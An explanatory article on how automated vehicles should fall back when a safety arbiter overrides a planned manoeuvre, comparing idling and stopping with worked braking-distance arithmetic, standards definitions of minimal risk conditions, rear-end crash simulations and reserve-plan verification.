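# Safe fallback actions when an autonomous vehicle's proposed action is overridden

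## What it means to override a driving action

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that software can steer, accelerate and brake for all or part of a trip. Many designs split the work between two components. The driving planner chooses the proposed action, which is what the vehicle should do next, such as changing lane or slowing for a junction. A safety arbiter then checks the proposed action and can reject or replace it. Designers include the arbiter because the planner can be wrong. A dirty sensor, a wrong prediction about another driver or a gap in the planner's training can produce a manoeuvre that seems sensible but causes a crash.

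An override occurs when the arbiter blocks a proposed action, and the fallback action is what the vehicle does instead. The fallback should be designed as carefully as the check, because the vehicle is usually moving when the override occurs, and the obvious substitutes, stopping or carrying on, can each cause a crash.

### The decision loop

Driving software runs in a loop that typically repeats several times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to estimate where the road, the vehicle and other road users are. The planner proposes an action based on that estimate, the arbiter checks it, and the actuators (the motors and valves that turn the wheels and apply the brakes) carry out the action if it passes. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) simulates cars that choose a new action every half second. A car at 50 km/h moves 6.9 m in that time.

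In this design, software predicts the outcome of each available action over the next two seconds, and the planner has instructions not to pick a dangerous action if a safe one exists. No arbiter can veto the planner's choice. In a merging test, the planner followed that instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where it had a safe option. In the other 1.3%, it picked a dangerous action that an arbiter would be there to override.

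Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, writes the check as a function of four inputs:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

The proposed action is a, and s is the estimated state of the world. C is the set of constraints in force, such as keeping clear of obstacles and staying on the road. The last input, e, is evidence about how reliable the estimate is, including sensor health. The result ρ takes one of five values: authorise, modify, block, fall back, or escalate to a human. In a cautious version of the check, an action passes only if it meets every constraint in every state consistent with the sensor data. Under that rule, a blurred camera can be enough to trigger an override, even if the proposed action would have been safe.

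Or's record of each decision also has an entry for the fallback, which may be empty when the arbiter authorises the action. For a moving vehicle, the entry must be filled in every other case, a requirement that designers used to ordinary software can easily miss.

### Why "reject" is an incomplete instruction

A program that refuses to delete a file doesn't have to do anything else, because the file stays as it was while the program waits.

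For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane 30 metres ahead. The planner proposes to pass the van on the left. The arbiter detects a motorcycle coming up fast in the left lane and rejects the manoeuvre. This keeps the car out of the motorcycle's way, but the car is still heading towards the van and will cover 13.9 m, nearly half the gap, in the next second.

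When a proposed action is overridden, the steering and brakes still need a command. Sending none is also a choice, because someone has to program what the lower-level controllers do when no new command arrives. The two common defaults are to continue as before and to stop.

### Idle and stop, defined exactly

In highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator that researchers use to test driving software, carrying on corresponds to the idle command. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, the simulator's documentation, a planner can choose among five commands: left, right, faster, slower and idle. These commands set a target lane and speed, and lower-level controllers steer and accelerate towards those targets. Idle leaves both targets unchanged.

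A car travelling at 40 km/h with a target of 50 km/h keeps accelerating under idle, so idle does not mean doing nothing or even holding the present speed. Idle, as defined, also does not slow the car for a van. In the street scene, a car already at its target speed reaches the van after about 2.2 seconds.

Idle is also the simulator's default. If the planner picks a command that the situation does not allow, such as a lane change at the edge of the road, the simulator treats it as idle. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* lists idle as available in every situation before testing the other commands. This is reasonable in a simulator, but if a designer copies the convention into a safety arbiter, the arbiter will respond to every veto with idle, even when the road ahead is blocked and that was the reason for the veto.

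Stopping differs from idle in that it takes the vehicle through a whole series of speeds and positions before it is finished. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed at the moment of the triggering event, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration, the rate at which the brakes take speed off. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before braking begins. For an automated vehicle, the reaction time includes the delay in the sensors, the computing and the brakes themselves. The second term is the braking distance. Braking at a steady rate from speed v takes v/a seconds, the average speed over that time is v/2, and multiplying the two gives v²/(2a).

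Suppose the car in the street scene takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s². It travels 6.9 m before the brakes engage and 16.1 m while braking, so it stops after 23 m and 2.8 seconds, 7 m short of the van. If it braked more gently, at 3 m/s², it would need 39 m to stop and would hit the van.

Timing matters as much as braking force. If the override comes one second later, only 16.1 m of the gap remain. Even at 9.8 m/s², roughly the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, the car needs 16.8 m to stop. It can no longer stop within the gap, even though the vehicle has no fault and the arbiter has not changed. Higher speed makes this worse, because doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second. From 100 km/h, the same firm stop takes 78 m.

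Or adds a fixed safety margin to the formula and compares the total with the clear distance ahead, minus the uncertainty in that distance. In his example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m to stop. If an obstruction cuts the reliably clear distance to 0.8 m, the arbiter should not authorise the movement, however high the planner's confidence.

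The formula accounts only for what is ahead of the vehicle. Hard braking can also cause a collision from behind, and *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects the idea that braking is inherently safe.

### Stationary, minimal risk, safe

A vehicle that has stopped is stationary, which means only that its speed is zero. It may be standing on a level crossing.

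*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and better known as J3016, gives the usual definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC). It is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that gets the vehicle there. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the MRM may be a stop in the current path, a move out of the traffic lanes, or a drive back to the depot.

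This definition sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. It requires only that the risk be lower than if the car kept driving, which may be very dangerous with a broken radar. A safe state does have an upper limit. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and concludes that an MRC "may exceed the accepted risk threshold" and so fail to be a safe state. For example, a car that has lost its forward sensors and stopped just beyond a blind bend on a fast road may well be in an MRC, since driving on without them would have been worse, but few people would call it safe.

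The standards are one source of the confusion. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component fault, equated the two ideas, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. A safe state also doesn't require the vehicle to stop, since a fault-free vehicle driving normally should be in a safe state the whole time.

Bryant Walker Smith, in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), argues that the J3016 definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition (MRC) is whatever stop a system can manage in its present condition, then any system that can stop achieves it, however poor the design. He proposes splitting the term into an attainable condition, which the driving system can reach with its remaining capabilities, and an expected condition, which it should reach given the state of the road and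 the rest of the vehicle. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be both. When a driving system loses critical sensors in a collision with a deer and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane is attainable but a stop on the shoulder is still expected, so in Smith's terms the system has failed. Smith acknowledges that this distinction requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious on which side a brake actuator falls.

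Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the minimal risk manoeuvre in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. They would not use that term for braking without any analysis of the vehicle's surroundings. Such braking may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but so may any other action.

These distinctions now matter in law. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, which is the test for a safe state. The UN drafters call the end of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance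 and interpretation document*, describes this condition as a full stop with the parking brake on and lists a stop in the lane as a possible example. A vehicle can therefore meet the requirement to reach the condition while standing somewhere dangerous. In an April 2026 comment on the draft, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe stopping place, and that the draft did not define such a place.

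### What triggers a fallback

The mildest trigger is a failed safety check, as in the street scene. The vehicle is working properly and can usually continue its trip with a substitute manoeuvre. SAE International's J3016 does not count this as a fallback. It uses the word only for responses to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably or to the vehicle leaving its permitted operating conditions. The research literature uses the word differently from the standards.

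Component faults range from one bad camera to a complete loss of power. The permitted operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the roads, weather, times of day and traffic for which the designers built the system. A vehicle can leave them by driving into roadworks or because the weather changes. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, adds the case of a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The right response depends heavily on the trigger and the setting. In BSI's examples, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop at once.

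A lost connection is a trigger for vehicles that a person drives or assists remotely by radio. If the vehicle has no automated driving system, nobody is left to steer. A vehicle that has one may be little better off. Brettin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated car that cannot handle a construction site and calls a remote operator to drive it through. If the link drops halfway, the operator has no control and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on for a proper minimal risk maneuver (MRM).

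In that case, as in others, the event that makes a fallback necessary also removes something the fallback needs. The table lists examples from SAE International (radar and power), the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (deer and driveshaft), Stolte and colleagues (steering) and the 2025 paper by Brettin and colleagues (connection).

| Event | What the fallback loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
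| A radar sensor fails | Reliable detection of objects in the path | Slower driving for a few seconds, if a person is ready to take over |
| Critical sensors break in a collision with a deer | Knowledge of whether the way to the shoulder is clear | A stop in the lane |
| The driveshaft breaks | Power to the wheels | Coasting and braking, perhaps not as far as a shoulder |
| The main electrical supply fails | Sensing, computing and electric steering, unless a backup supply exists | An MRM on backup power |
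| One of two steering motors fails | Part of the steering force | Full or reduced steering, depending on the strength of the other motor |
| The remote connection drops, with no automated driving on board | All steering decisions | Braking with the wheels straight or at a fixed angle, and a risk of leaving the lane |

J3016 uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the worst of these events. After something has completely disabled the driving system, the vehicle itself makes a controlled stop in its path. SAE International does not count the result as an MRC, so a car stopped in its lane may or may not be in an MRC, depending on what brought it there.

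One way to prepare for such losses is to give the fallback its own equipment. Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, an emergency stop system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the main driving software is working normally, it continually produces a trajectory for the car to follow now and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt uses separate sensors to detect obstacles on the emergency path and calculates how fast the car can travel along it without hitting any. A selector, which is a simple kind of safety arbiter, monitors the condition of the components and passes either the normal or the emergency trajectory to the steering and brakes. Safe Halt can therefore steer the car to a chosen stopping place after the main software fails, slowing for obstacles on the way. However, it relies on a path that the main software planned before failing, and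 the selector has to keep working no matter what else fails.

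## Working out what a stop or an idle action does

A designer judging a stop as a fallback has to consider the traffic behind the vehicle as well as ahead, because the driver behind must notice the braking and respond. An idle action doesn't surprise the driver behind, but it closes the gap in front. Simple arithmetic gives a usable estimate of both effects.

### A stop, seen from the car behind

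An automated car is driving at 50 km/h on a straight, level, dry street, and a second car is following at the same speed. The automated car's arbiter overrides a proposed action, and the fallback is to stop in the lane at 3.41 m/s², the rate that traffic engineering standards use for an ordinary driver's braking. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at the same rate.

Each car needs 28.3 m of braking to stop, but the second car first covers 20.8 m at full speed while its driver reacts. It therefore avoids a collision only if the gap was at least 20.8 m when the front car began to brake. The general formula is

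g = v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a)

where g is the gap needed, v the starting speed of both cars, t the second driver's reaction time, a the front car's deceleration and b the second car's. When both brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and only v·t remains. A driver who follows at a gap of one second and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front, whatever the speed and however hard the two of them brake.

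The formula changes if the front car brakes more gently than the one behind. The cars are then closest while both are still moving, at the moment when their speeds match, and the gap opens again after that. The gap needed becomes

g = a·b·t² / (2(b − a))

Suppose the front car brakes at half the earlier rate. The speeds match three seconds after it starts braking, and by then the second car has gained only 3.8 m. A gap of that size is now enough, but the front car needs 57 m to stop instead of 28 m.

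| Front car's deceleration | Front car's braking distance | Gap needed behind, 1.5 s reaction | Gap needed behind, 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m/s² | 57 m | 3.8 m | 10.7 m |
| 3.41 m/s² | 28 m | 20.8 m | 34.7 m |
| 6.5 m/s² | 15 m | 34.3 m | 48.2 m |

The second driver brakes at 3.41 m/s² in every row. The last row matters most for automated vehicles because software can command an emergency stop immediately, while a surprised human may brake only moderately.

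The harder a vehicle brakes, the more likely it is to be hit from behind and the less likely it is to hit something ahead. No braking rate is safe in itself, but a designer can choose one that balances the two risks.

The same arithmetic gives the impact speed. If the second driver follows one second (13.9 m) behind and both cars brake at 3.41 m/s², they collide about 3.5 seconds after the front car starts braking, with the second car moving 18 km/h faster than the first.

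### How long an idle action can last

Now the front car keeps its lane and speed, and a stationary obstacle stands 40 m ahead. The car has to begin braking while the remaining distance still exceeds its braking distance, so the longest it can idle is

T = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

with D the distance to the obstacle. At 50 km/h and 6.5 m/s², T is 1.8 seconds. At 3.41 m/s² it is only 0.8 seconds.

The vehicle's own delay uses up part of that time. With the half-second delay from the earlier street example, 1.3 seconds remain for the harder stop and 0.3 seconds for the gentler one. If the planner chooses an action every half second, as in the simulation by Qu and colleagues, the car has time for two more idle decisions before a hard stop and none before a gentle one.

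Braking slightly too late has a large effect. A car that starts its 6.5 m/s² stop half a second after the last braking point still reaches the obstacle at 34 km/h, because braking removes most of the speed in the last few metres.

Idling also makes the eventual stop worse for the driver behind. If the car brakes at once, it needs to decelerate at 2.4 m/s² to stop within the 40 m. After one second of idling it needs 3.7 m/s², and after a second and a half 5.0 m/s². With something stationary ahead, the longer the car idles, the harder it has to brake, even if a designer thinks of idling as a way to wait for better information.

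If the object ahead is instead a bus travelling at 30 km/h, the car closes the 40 m gap at only 20 km/h. As long as the bus keeps its speed, the car can idle for more than six seconds before it must brake at either rate. On an empty road idle has no such deadline, and a vehicle whose lane change has been vetoed can often stay in its lane.

### The gaps that drivers leave

A stop is more dangerous in practice when following drivers leave less room. In their 2025 paper on remotely driven cars that brake when the radio link fails, Brettin and colleagues used uniD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected pairs of vehicles in which one followed the other for at least a second, with both pointing the same way to within 15 degrees and no more than 1 m out of line. They excluded pairs with a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle beside or between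 them. Every video frame of each remaining pair became a start scene, for a total of about 186,000. In each scene, the front vehicle lost its connection and immediately braked to a standstill, and the simulation checked whether the car or van behind ran into it.

Brettin and colleagues ran each scene with two models of the following driver. In the "sudden braking" model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The other is the intelligent driver model, a formula from traffic-flow research that continuously sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its driver's preferred speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. They capped this model's braking at the same 3.41 m/s² and delayed its commands by the reaction time.

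The table gives the share of start scenes that ended in a collision, first with the front vehicle braking at 3.41 m/s² and then at half that rate.

| Reaction time | Harder stop, sudden braking | Harder stop, intelligent driver | Gentler stop, sudden braking | Gentler stop, intelligent driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.5 s | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
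| 1.0 s | 8.06% | 8.74% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 1.5 s | 27.44% | 46.65% | 6.24% | 7.19% |
| 2.0 s | 49.04% | 73.09% | 19.12% | 34.96% |
| 2.5 s | 65.13% | 86.09% | 37.44% | 82.63% |

The two-car calculation explains most of the second column. When both vehicles brake equally hard, the follower needs a time gap as long as its driver's reaction time, so the column roughly shows the share of drivers on this road who followed more closely than each gap. About 8% followed within one second and about half within two. The calculation also explains why harder braking by both vehicles changed little. With both braking at 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the intelligent driver model gave 10.25%, compared with 8.74% at the lower rate. Brettin and colleagues did not simulate the case that the calculation suggests is worst, in which an automated car stops at 6.5 m/s² in front of a human who brakes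 at 3.41 m/s².

The choice of row therefore matters a great deal. Brettin and colleagues cite one study that used a reaction time of two seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and an American road design standard that uses 2.5. They acknowledge that their deceleration of 3.41 m/s² is also open to argument. In the studies they compare, ordinary braking is about 2 to 3 m/s² and emergency braking is 6 to 6.5. They chose a value in between because many drivers do not brake as hard as the car allows.

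I would put less weight on the last figures for the intelligent driver model. 

The reaction delay applies to every command in that model, so a driver with a 2.5-second delay responds throughout the stop to road conditions from 2.5 seconds earlier. But a real driver who has begun to brake keeps watching the car ahead.

Brettin and colleagues make clear that their percentages are shares of start scenes. Estimating a crash frequency would also require knowing how often the connection fails and how often another vehicle is close behind when it does. Successive frames of the same pair of vehicles are also nearly the same scene. For example, all the collisions at zero reaction time come from 63 scenes of a single pair, in which the second driver was probably closing in for a moment. The simulation covers one stretch of road, with no slopes or slippery surfaces. Neither vehicle can steer, and the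 following car has no automatic emergency braking, which might prevent or soften many of the collisions. The result still shows that an immediate stop can cause a crash in ordinary traffic, without any rare combination of events.

Rear-end crashes are common even when the car in front has a visible reason to brake. US police reported nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

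### How bad the collision is

Brettin and colleagues argue against dismissing the harm from rear-end crashes in the city, although these are often minor and a designer might accept some of them to stop a car that nobody is controlling. They apply ISO 21448 and treat the fallback itself as the source of the hazard, because the brakes work as specified and the fault is in the specification. An automotive guideline that they cite assigns at least the lowest injury class to front and rear impacts above a threshold of 4 to 10 km/h. The 18 km/h impact calculated earlier exceeds that threshold.

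Their example of a worse case is a truck behind the car. If a 1.5-tonne car hits the back of another 1.5-tonne car while moving 18 km/h faster, and the two stay together, conservation of momentum means the front car's speed jumps by 9 km/h. If a 15-tonne truck hits it instead, the jump felt by the front car's occupants is about 16 km/h, nearly the full difference in speed.

If the automated car is empty, that removes only some of the danger of a truck hitting it from behind. The truck driver can still be injured, and the impact can push the car onto a pavement where people are walking. The automated car can also cause a crash that it isn't part of, if the truck stops in time but the vehicle behind hits the truck.

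Brettin and colleagues go further and suggest that this kind of fallback could add more risk than it removes, since human drivers rarely brake so hard without a reason that others can see. That is plausible if only rear-end crashes are counted, but their simulation leaves out the collisions ahead that the stop prevents.

### How other drivers cope

The simulated followers could only brake. Real drivers can also steer, and Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, tested how they respond. In a driving simulator, 35 people drove on a motorway and encountered automated vehicles whose lane was blocked by a stranded vehicle. The automated vehicle stopped in its lane, stopped on the hard shoulder or swerved left around the obstacle. The swerve represented an occupant grabbing the wheel during an MRM, as most participants did in two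 of Karakaya's earlier experiments. Each participant encountered all three manoeuvres twice, once from directly behind and once from the next lane.

Before the test, each participant braked and swerved in an easy situation and in an urgent one. Karakaya compared each participant's driving in the test with those runs, so that a driver who always brakes hard would not appear to be in trouble. The study also measured time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present motion, and counted anything under 1.6 seconds as dangerous.

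| Result for drivers directly behind | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Swerve to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 1.36 s | 1.42 s | 1.49 s |
| Dangerous time to collision | 24 of 33 drivers | 10 of 29 | 16 of 31 |
| Reaction "critical" or "rather critical" on the personal scale | 21 of 34 | 11 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Drivers who later called it dangerous | 31% | 14% | 52% |

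The in-lane stop was the hardest manoeuvre to handle on both driving measures, and the stop on the shoulder was the easiest. But more participants called the swerve dangerous than called the in-lane stop dangerous, so a survey alone would have ranked the manoeuvres wrongly.

Of the 34 drivers behind a car that stopped in its lane, 29 changed lane and five braked to a standstill. None hit it at speed, but one brushed it while passing, in a simulator that did not display the outline of the participant's own car. Karakaya counted only one crash, of a kind that a simulation of two cars in a single lane cannot produce. A driver in the next lane, who had no need to react, moved further left to make room and collided with traffic coming from behind.

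The two-car formula largely reconciles these results with those of Brettin and colleagues, who regard the collision as uncontrollable for the following driver. Karakaya's automated vehicle braked at 4 m/s² from about 80 km/h with the participant 40 m behind, a gap of 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.36 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of 30 m. The average participant therefore had about 10 m to spare, and in the urgent practice runs participants braked at well over twice the automated vehicle's rate.

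The participants also had other advantages. They were mostly young students, they knew that automated vehicles might reach their limits, and a stranded vehicle ahead explained the braking. A following driver can't see that a vehicle is braking because it lost its radio connection. The average of about 1.4 seconds is therefore more likely to be too short than too long for a real override on a city street, where there may also be no free lane to move into.

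### Evidence from cars that brake for no reason

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars provides indirect evidence of what a fallback stop does on public roads. The system brakes when a collision seems imminent, and sometimes when nothing is there. To the driver behind, a false activation looks much like an automated vehicle stopping because its arbiter ordered it to.

The largest set of reports concerns a milder form of braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation covering 695,000 Teslas, after reports of cars slowing without cause while cruise control or a more advanced driver assistance system was on. The agency had about 25,900 reports of this and none of crashes. At highway speed, cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. They did not stop or leave their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to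 cancel the braking.

A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², almost exactly the rate in the Brettin simulation, but it ends sooner. At 110 km/h, a car following at 1.5 seconds is 46 m behind. If its driver doesn't react during the braking, the gap shrinks by less than 7 m. If the front car then holds its new speed, almost six more seconds pass before the cars collide. Slowing briefly therefore gives the following driver far more time to react than a full stop at the same rate. However, an automated vehicle with nobody on board has no driver to cancel a mistake.

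Other investigations did find crashes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks and lists 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The manufacturer told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. But in some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in a trucking magazine.

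In 2024, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to unneeded braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord. Injury incidents outnumber crashes, which suggests that the braking itself may have hurt some occupants. In a separate Honda investigation the following year, only three of the 475 reports NHTSA had alleged a crash.

These counts cannot give a crash rate, because owners are more likely to complain after a crash and nobody knows how many false activations went unreported. The summaries also do not count hits from behind separately from other crashes. They do show that unexpected braking sometimes ends in injury, and the Tesla case suggests that short, partial braking is much less dangerous.

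NHTSA still regards the size of the risk as an open question. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it proposed to delay its rule for new cars and asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

Emergency braking systems are not a ready-made fallback either. Brettin and colleagues point out that engineers design them to reduce harm when a crash is imminent. They do not drive the car, and triggering them when no crash is imminent can itself be hazardous.

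### Standing still on a fast road

After the vehicle stops, it can still be hit from behind, because every approaching driver has to avoid a stationary obstacle. A driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s² needs 183 m to stop from 100 km/h and 63 m from 50 km/h.

Other traffic can hide the stopped vehicle until much later than that. Suppose a truck changes lane 30 m before a stationary car, and another car is following the truck at a gap of two seconds, or 56 m. The following driver first sees the stationary car 86 m ahead. Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6.5 m/s², stopping takes 101 m. Unless the driver can swerve, the following car hits the stationary one at about 50 km/h.

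Karakaya advises against stopping in the middle or left lane of a motorway, because traffic there is faster (in countries that drive on the right) and a larger difference in speed makes a crash more severe. The advice is based on that relationship, not on a count of stopped vehicles that were hit. The same in-lane stop can therefore have very different consequences depending on which lane of the road the vehicle is in.

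### When the road changes the calculation

All the distances so far assume that the tyres can deliver the braking the software commands. On a level road, the maximum deceleration is roughly μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. μ is close to 1 for good tyres on dry asphalt, perhaps 0.3 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. A car at 50 km/h therefore needs at least 33 m to stop on snow and 98 m on ice, whatever deceleration the arbiter commands. If an idling car at that speed is 40 m from an obstacle, it must start braking within half a second to stop in time on snow, and on ice it needed to start 58 m earlier.

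Bad weather can trigger an override, so a fallback that assumes dry-road braking is least accurate in the conditions where it is most likely to be needed. Grip can also differ between the automated vehicle and the car behind it. If the automated vehicle brakes on clear asphalt while the car behind is still on ice, only the car behind needs a longer braking distance.

Bends reduce the available braking too, because the tyres use the same grip to turn and to slow down. As an approximation,

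(braking)² + (v²/r)² ≤ (μ·g)²

where r is the radius of the bend. At 50 km/h on a bend of 40 m radius, turning alone takes 4.8 m/s². On a wet road with μ at 0.6 the total is 5.9 m/s², which leaves about 3.4 m/s² for braking. The vehicle can brake harder as it slows, since the demands of turning fall with the square of the speed. A fallback that orders 6 m/s² at the start of such a bend asks for more than the tyres have, and the car may run wide or slide.

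Gentle braking protects the driver behind but lengthens the stop, and Brettin and colleagues note that a longer stop makes a vehicle that has lost its steering commands more likely to leave its lane. If the wheels are straight and the road bends with radius r, the car drifts about d²/(2r) from the centre of its lane over a stopping distance d. On a gentle bend of 200 m radius at 50 km/h, braking at 6.5 m/s² leaves the car half a metre off centre. Braking at 3.41 m/s² leaves it 2 m off, with part of the car in the next lane or off the road. At half that rate the drift is about 8 m, which can take the car into oncoming traffic.

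### Where the stop ends

Some places are dangerous to stop in, however smoothly the vehicle stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents that include unplanned robotaxi stops that blocked light rail and streetcars in San Francisco. The paper argues that stopping as a fallback assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. A train can't steer around one, and at 100 km/h it needs nearly 400 m to stop even if it brakes at 1 m/s².

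A car told to stop can easily end up on the rails. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is travelling at 50 km/h towards a level crossing with a danger zone 10 m long. If it brakes at 3.41 m/s², it stops at least partly inside the zone whenever it begins braking between 14 and 28 m before the zone. The car covers that stretch in about one second. Changing the braking rate moves the stretch without making it shorter. At a junction 20 m across, the stretch is longer, and the car takes nearly 1.8 seconds to cover it.

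If the override comes 20 m before the crossing, the moderate stop that seemed a reasonable compromise on an ordinary street is the worst choice, because it leaves the front of the car 8 m inside the zone. Braking at 6.5 m/s² stops the car 5 m short of the zone, but a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s² needs a 34 m gap to avoid a collision. If no train is coming and the road is free for 33 m beyond the zone, idling takes the whole car across in 2.5 seconds, and it can then brake at the moderate rate. If a queue begins 25 m beyond the zone, the car can still fit by braking at 6.5 m/s² once it has cleared the rails.

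## Accepting an action only while a tested fallback remains

A one-second delay could leave the car near the level crossing with no good fallback, so an arbiter that starts searching for one only after overriding an action may be too late. The main preventive method is for the arbiter to accept a proposed action only if a reserve plan will still work from the state in which that action leaves the vehicle. A reserve plan is a complete fallback trajectory, checked in advance, that ends in a state the vehicle can safely hold, such as standing still in a suitable place.

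### Testing the state that an action leads to

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its planner proposes a new action every half second. The sensors guarantee that the next 45 m of road will stay free. The reserve plan is to brake at 6 m/s², and to keep the arithmetic short, the brakes respond at once. The arbiter accepts an action if

D − d ≥ v′² / (2b)

where D is the free road before the action, d the distance the car covers during the half-second step, v′ its speed at the end of the step and b the deceleration in the reserve plan. The left side is the road that remains, and the right side is the braking distance from the new speed.

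| Time | Proposed action | Free road left afterwards | Braking distance afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 34.75 m | 36.75 m | Reject |
| 0 s | Idle | 35 m | 33.3 m | Accept |
| 0.5 s | Idle again | 25 m | 33.3 m | Reject and start the reserve braking |

Accelerating uses only 25 cm more road than idling, but it adds 3.4 m to the braking distance, so it fails the test. The first idle passes with 1.7 m to spare. After a second idle, the car would need 8.3 m more free road to stop than it has, so the arbiter overrides that idle. The car brakes instead and stops 1.7 m before the end of the free road.

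An arbiter that tested only the present state could allow an unsafe action. Half a second into the example, the car has 35 m of free road and needs 33.3 m to stop, so this arbiter would allow the second idle. Braking would then start with 25 m left, and the car would reach the end of the free road at 36 km/h.

The stretch of road known to be clear usually moves forward with the car. If the sensors confirm 45 m of clear road ahead at every step, idling at 20 m/s always passes the test and accelerating always fails, so the test works as a speed limit. The highest speed at which the car can idle for one more step and still stop within that distance is 20.4 m/s, or 18.9 m/s if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. With that delay, the arbiter in the example would have rejected even the first idle.

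### Why the car always has a plan

The test supports a proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true at the start and carries over from each step to the next. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) sets out the argument for a car that replans continually.

The car begins parked, with a reserve plan to stay parked. Suppose that at some later step it has a valid reserve plan. The planner proposes an action, and the arbiter looks for a new reserve plan that starts where the action ends. If it finds one, the car executes the action and the new plan replaces the old. If it finds none, the car carries out the old plan. In both cases the car still has a valid plan at the next step, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

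This works only if the old plan is still valid when the car needs it. The arbiter therefore checks each reserve plan, all the way to a stop, against every movement that other road users might make within stated limits, including unlikely ones.

Koschi, Pek and colleagues also count a check as successful only if it finishes before the action is due to begin. A slow check therefore causes an unnecessary fallback, which is much better than taking an unchecked action. The car can resume normal driving partway through the fallback, as soon as a new action passes the check.

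### What the proof takes for granted

The proof holds only if its assumptions about sensing, braking and other people are true. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (2018), Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. To account for what lies out of view, they place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' range, and the car must always be able to stop before reaching it. An undetected object closer than that edge invalidates the guarantee, however carefully the software checks its plans.

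The reserve plan must also use a deceleration the car can achieve on that road. On packed snow the car in the example needs 68 m to stop, so an arbiter still using 6 m/s² would accept the first idle even though the car already could not stop within 45 m.

The 2018 paper also makes assumptions about other drivers. They have a known maximum acceleration and braking rate, keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, do not reverse in a lane, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and do not speed up while someone overtakes them. A designer can drop any of these assumptions, but the space that other vehicles might occupy then grows, which leaves the car with fewer safe states.

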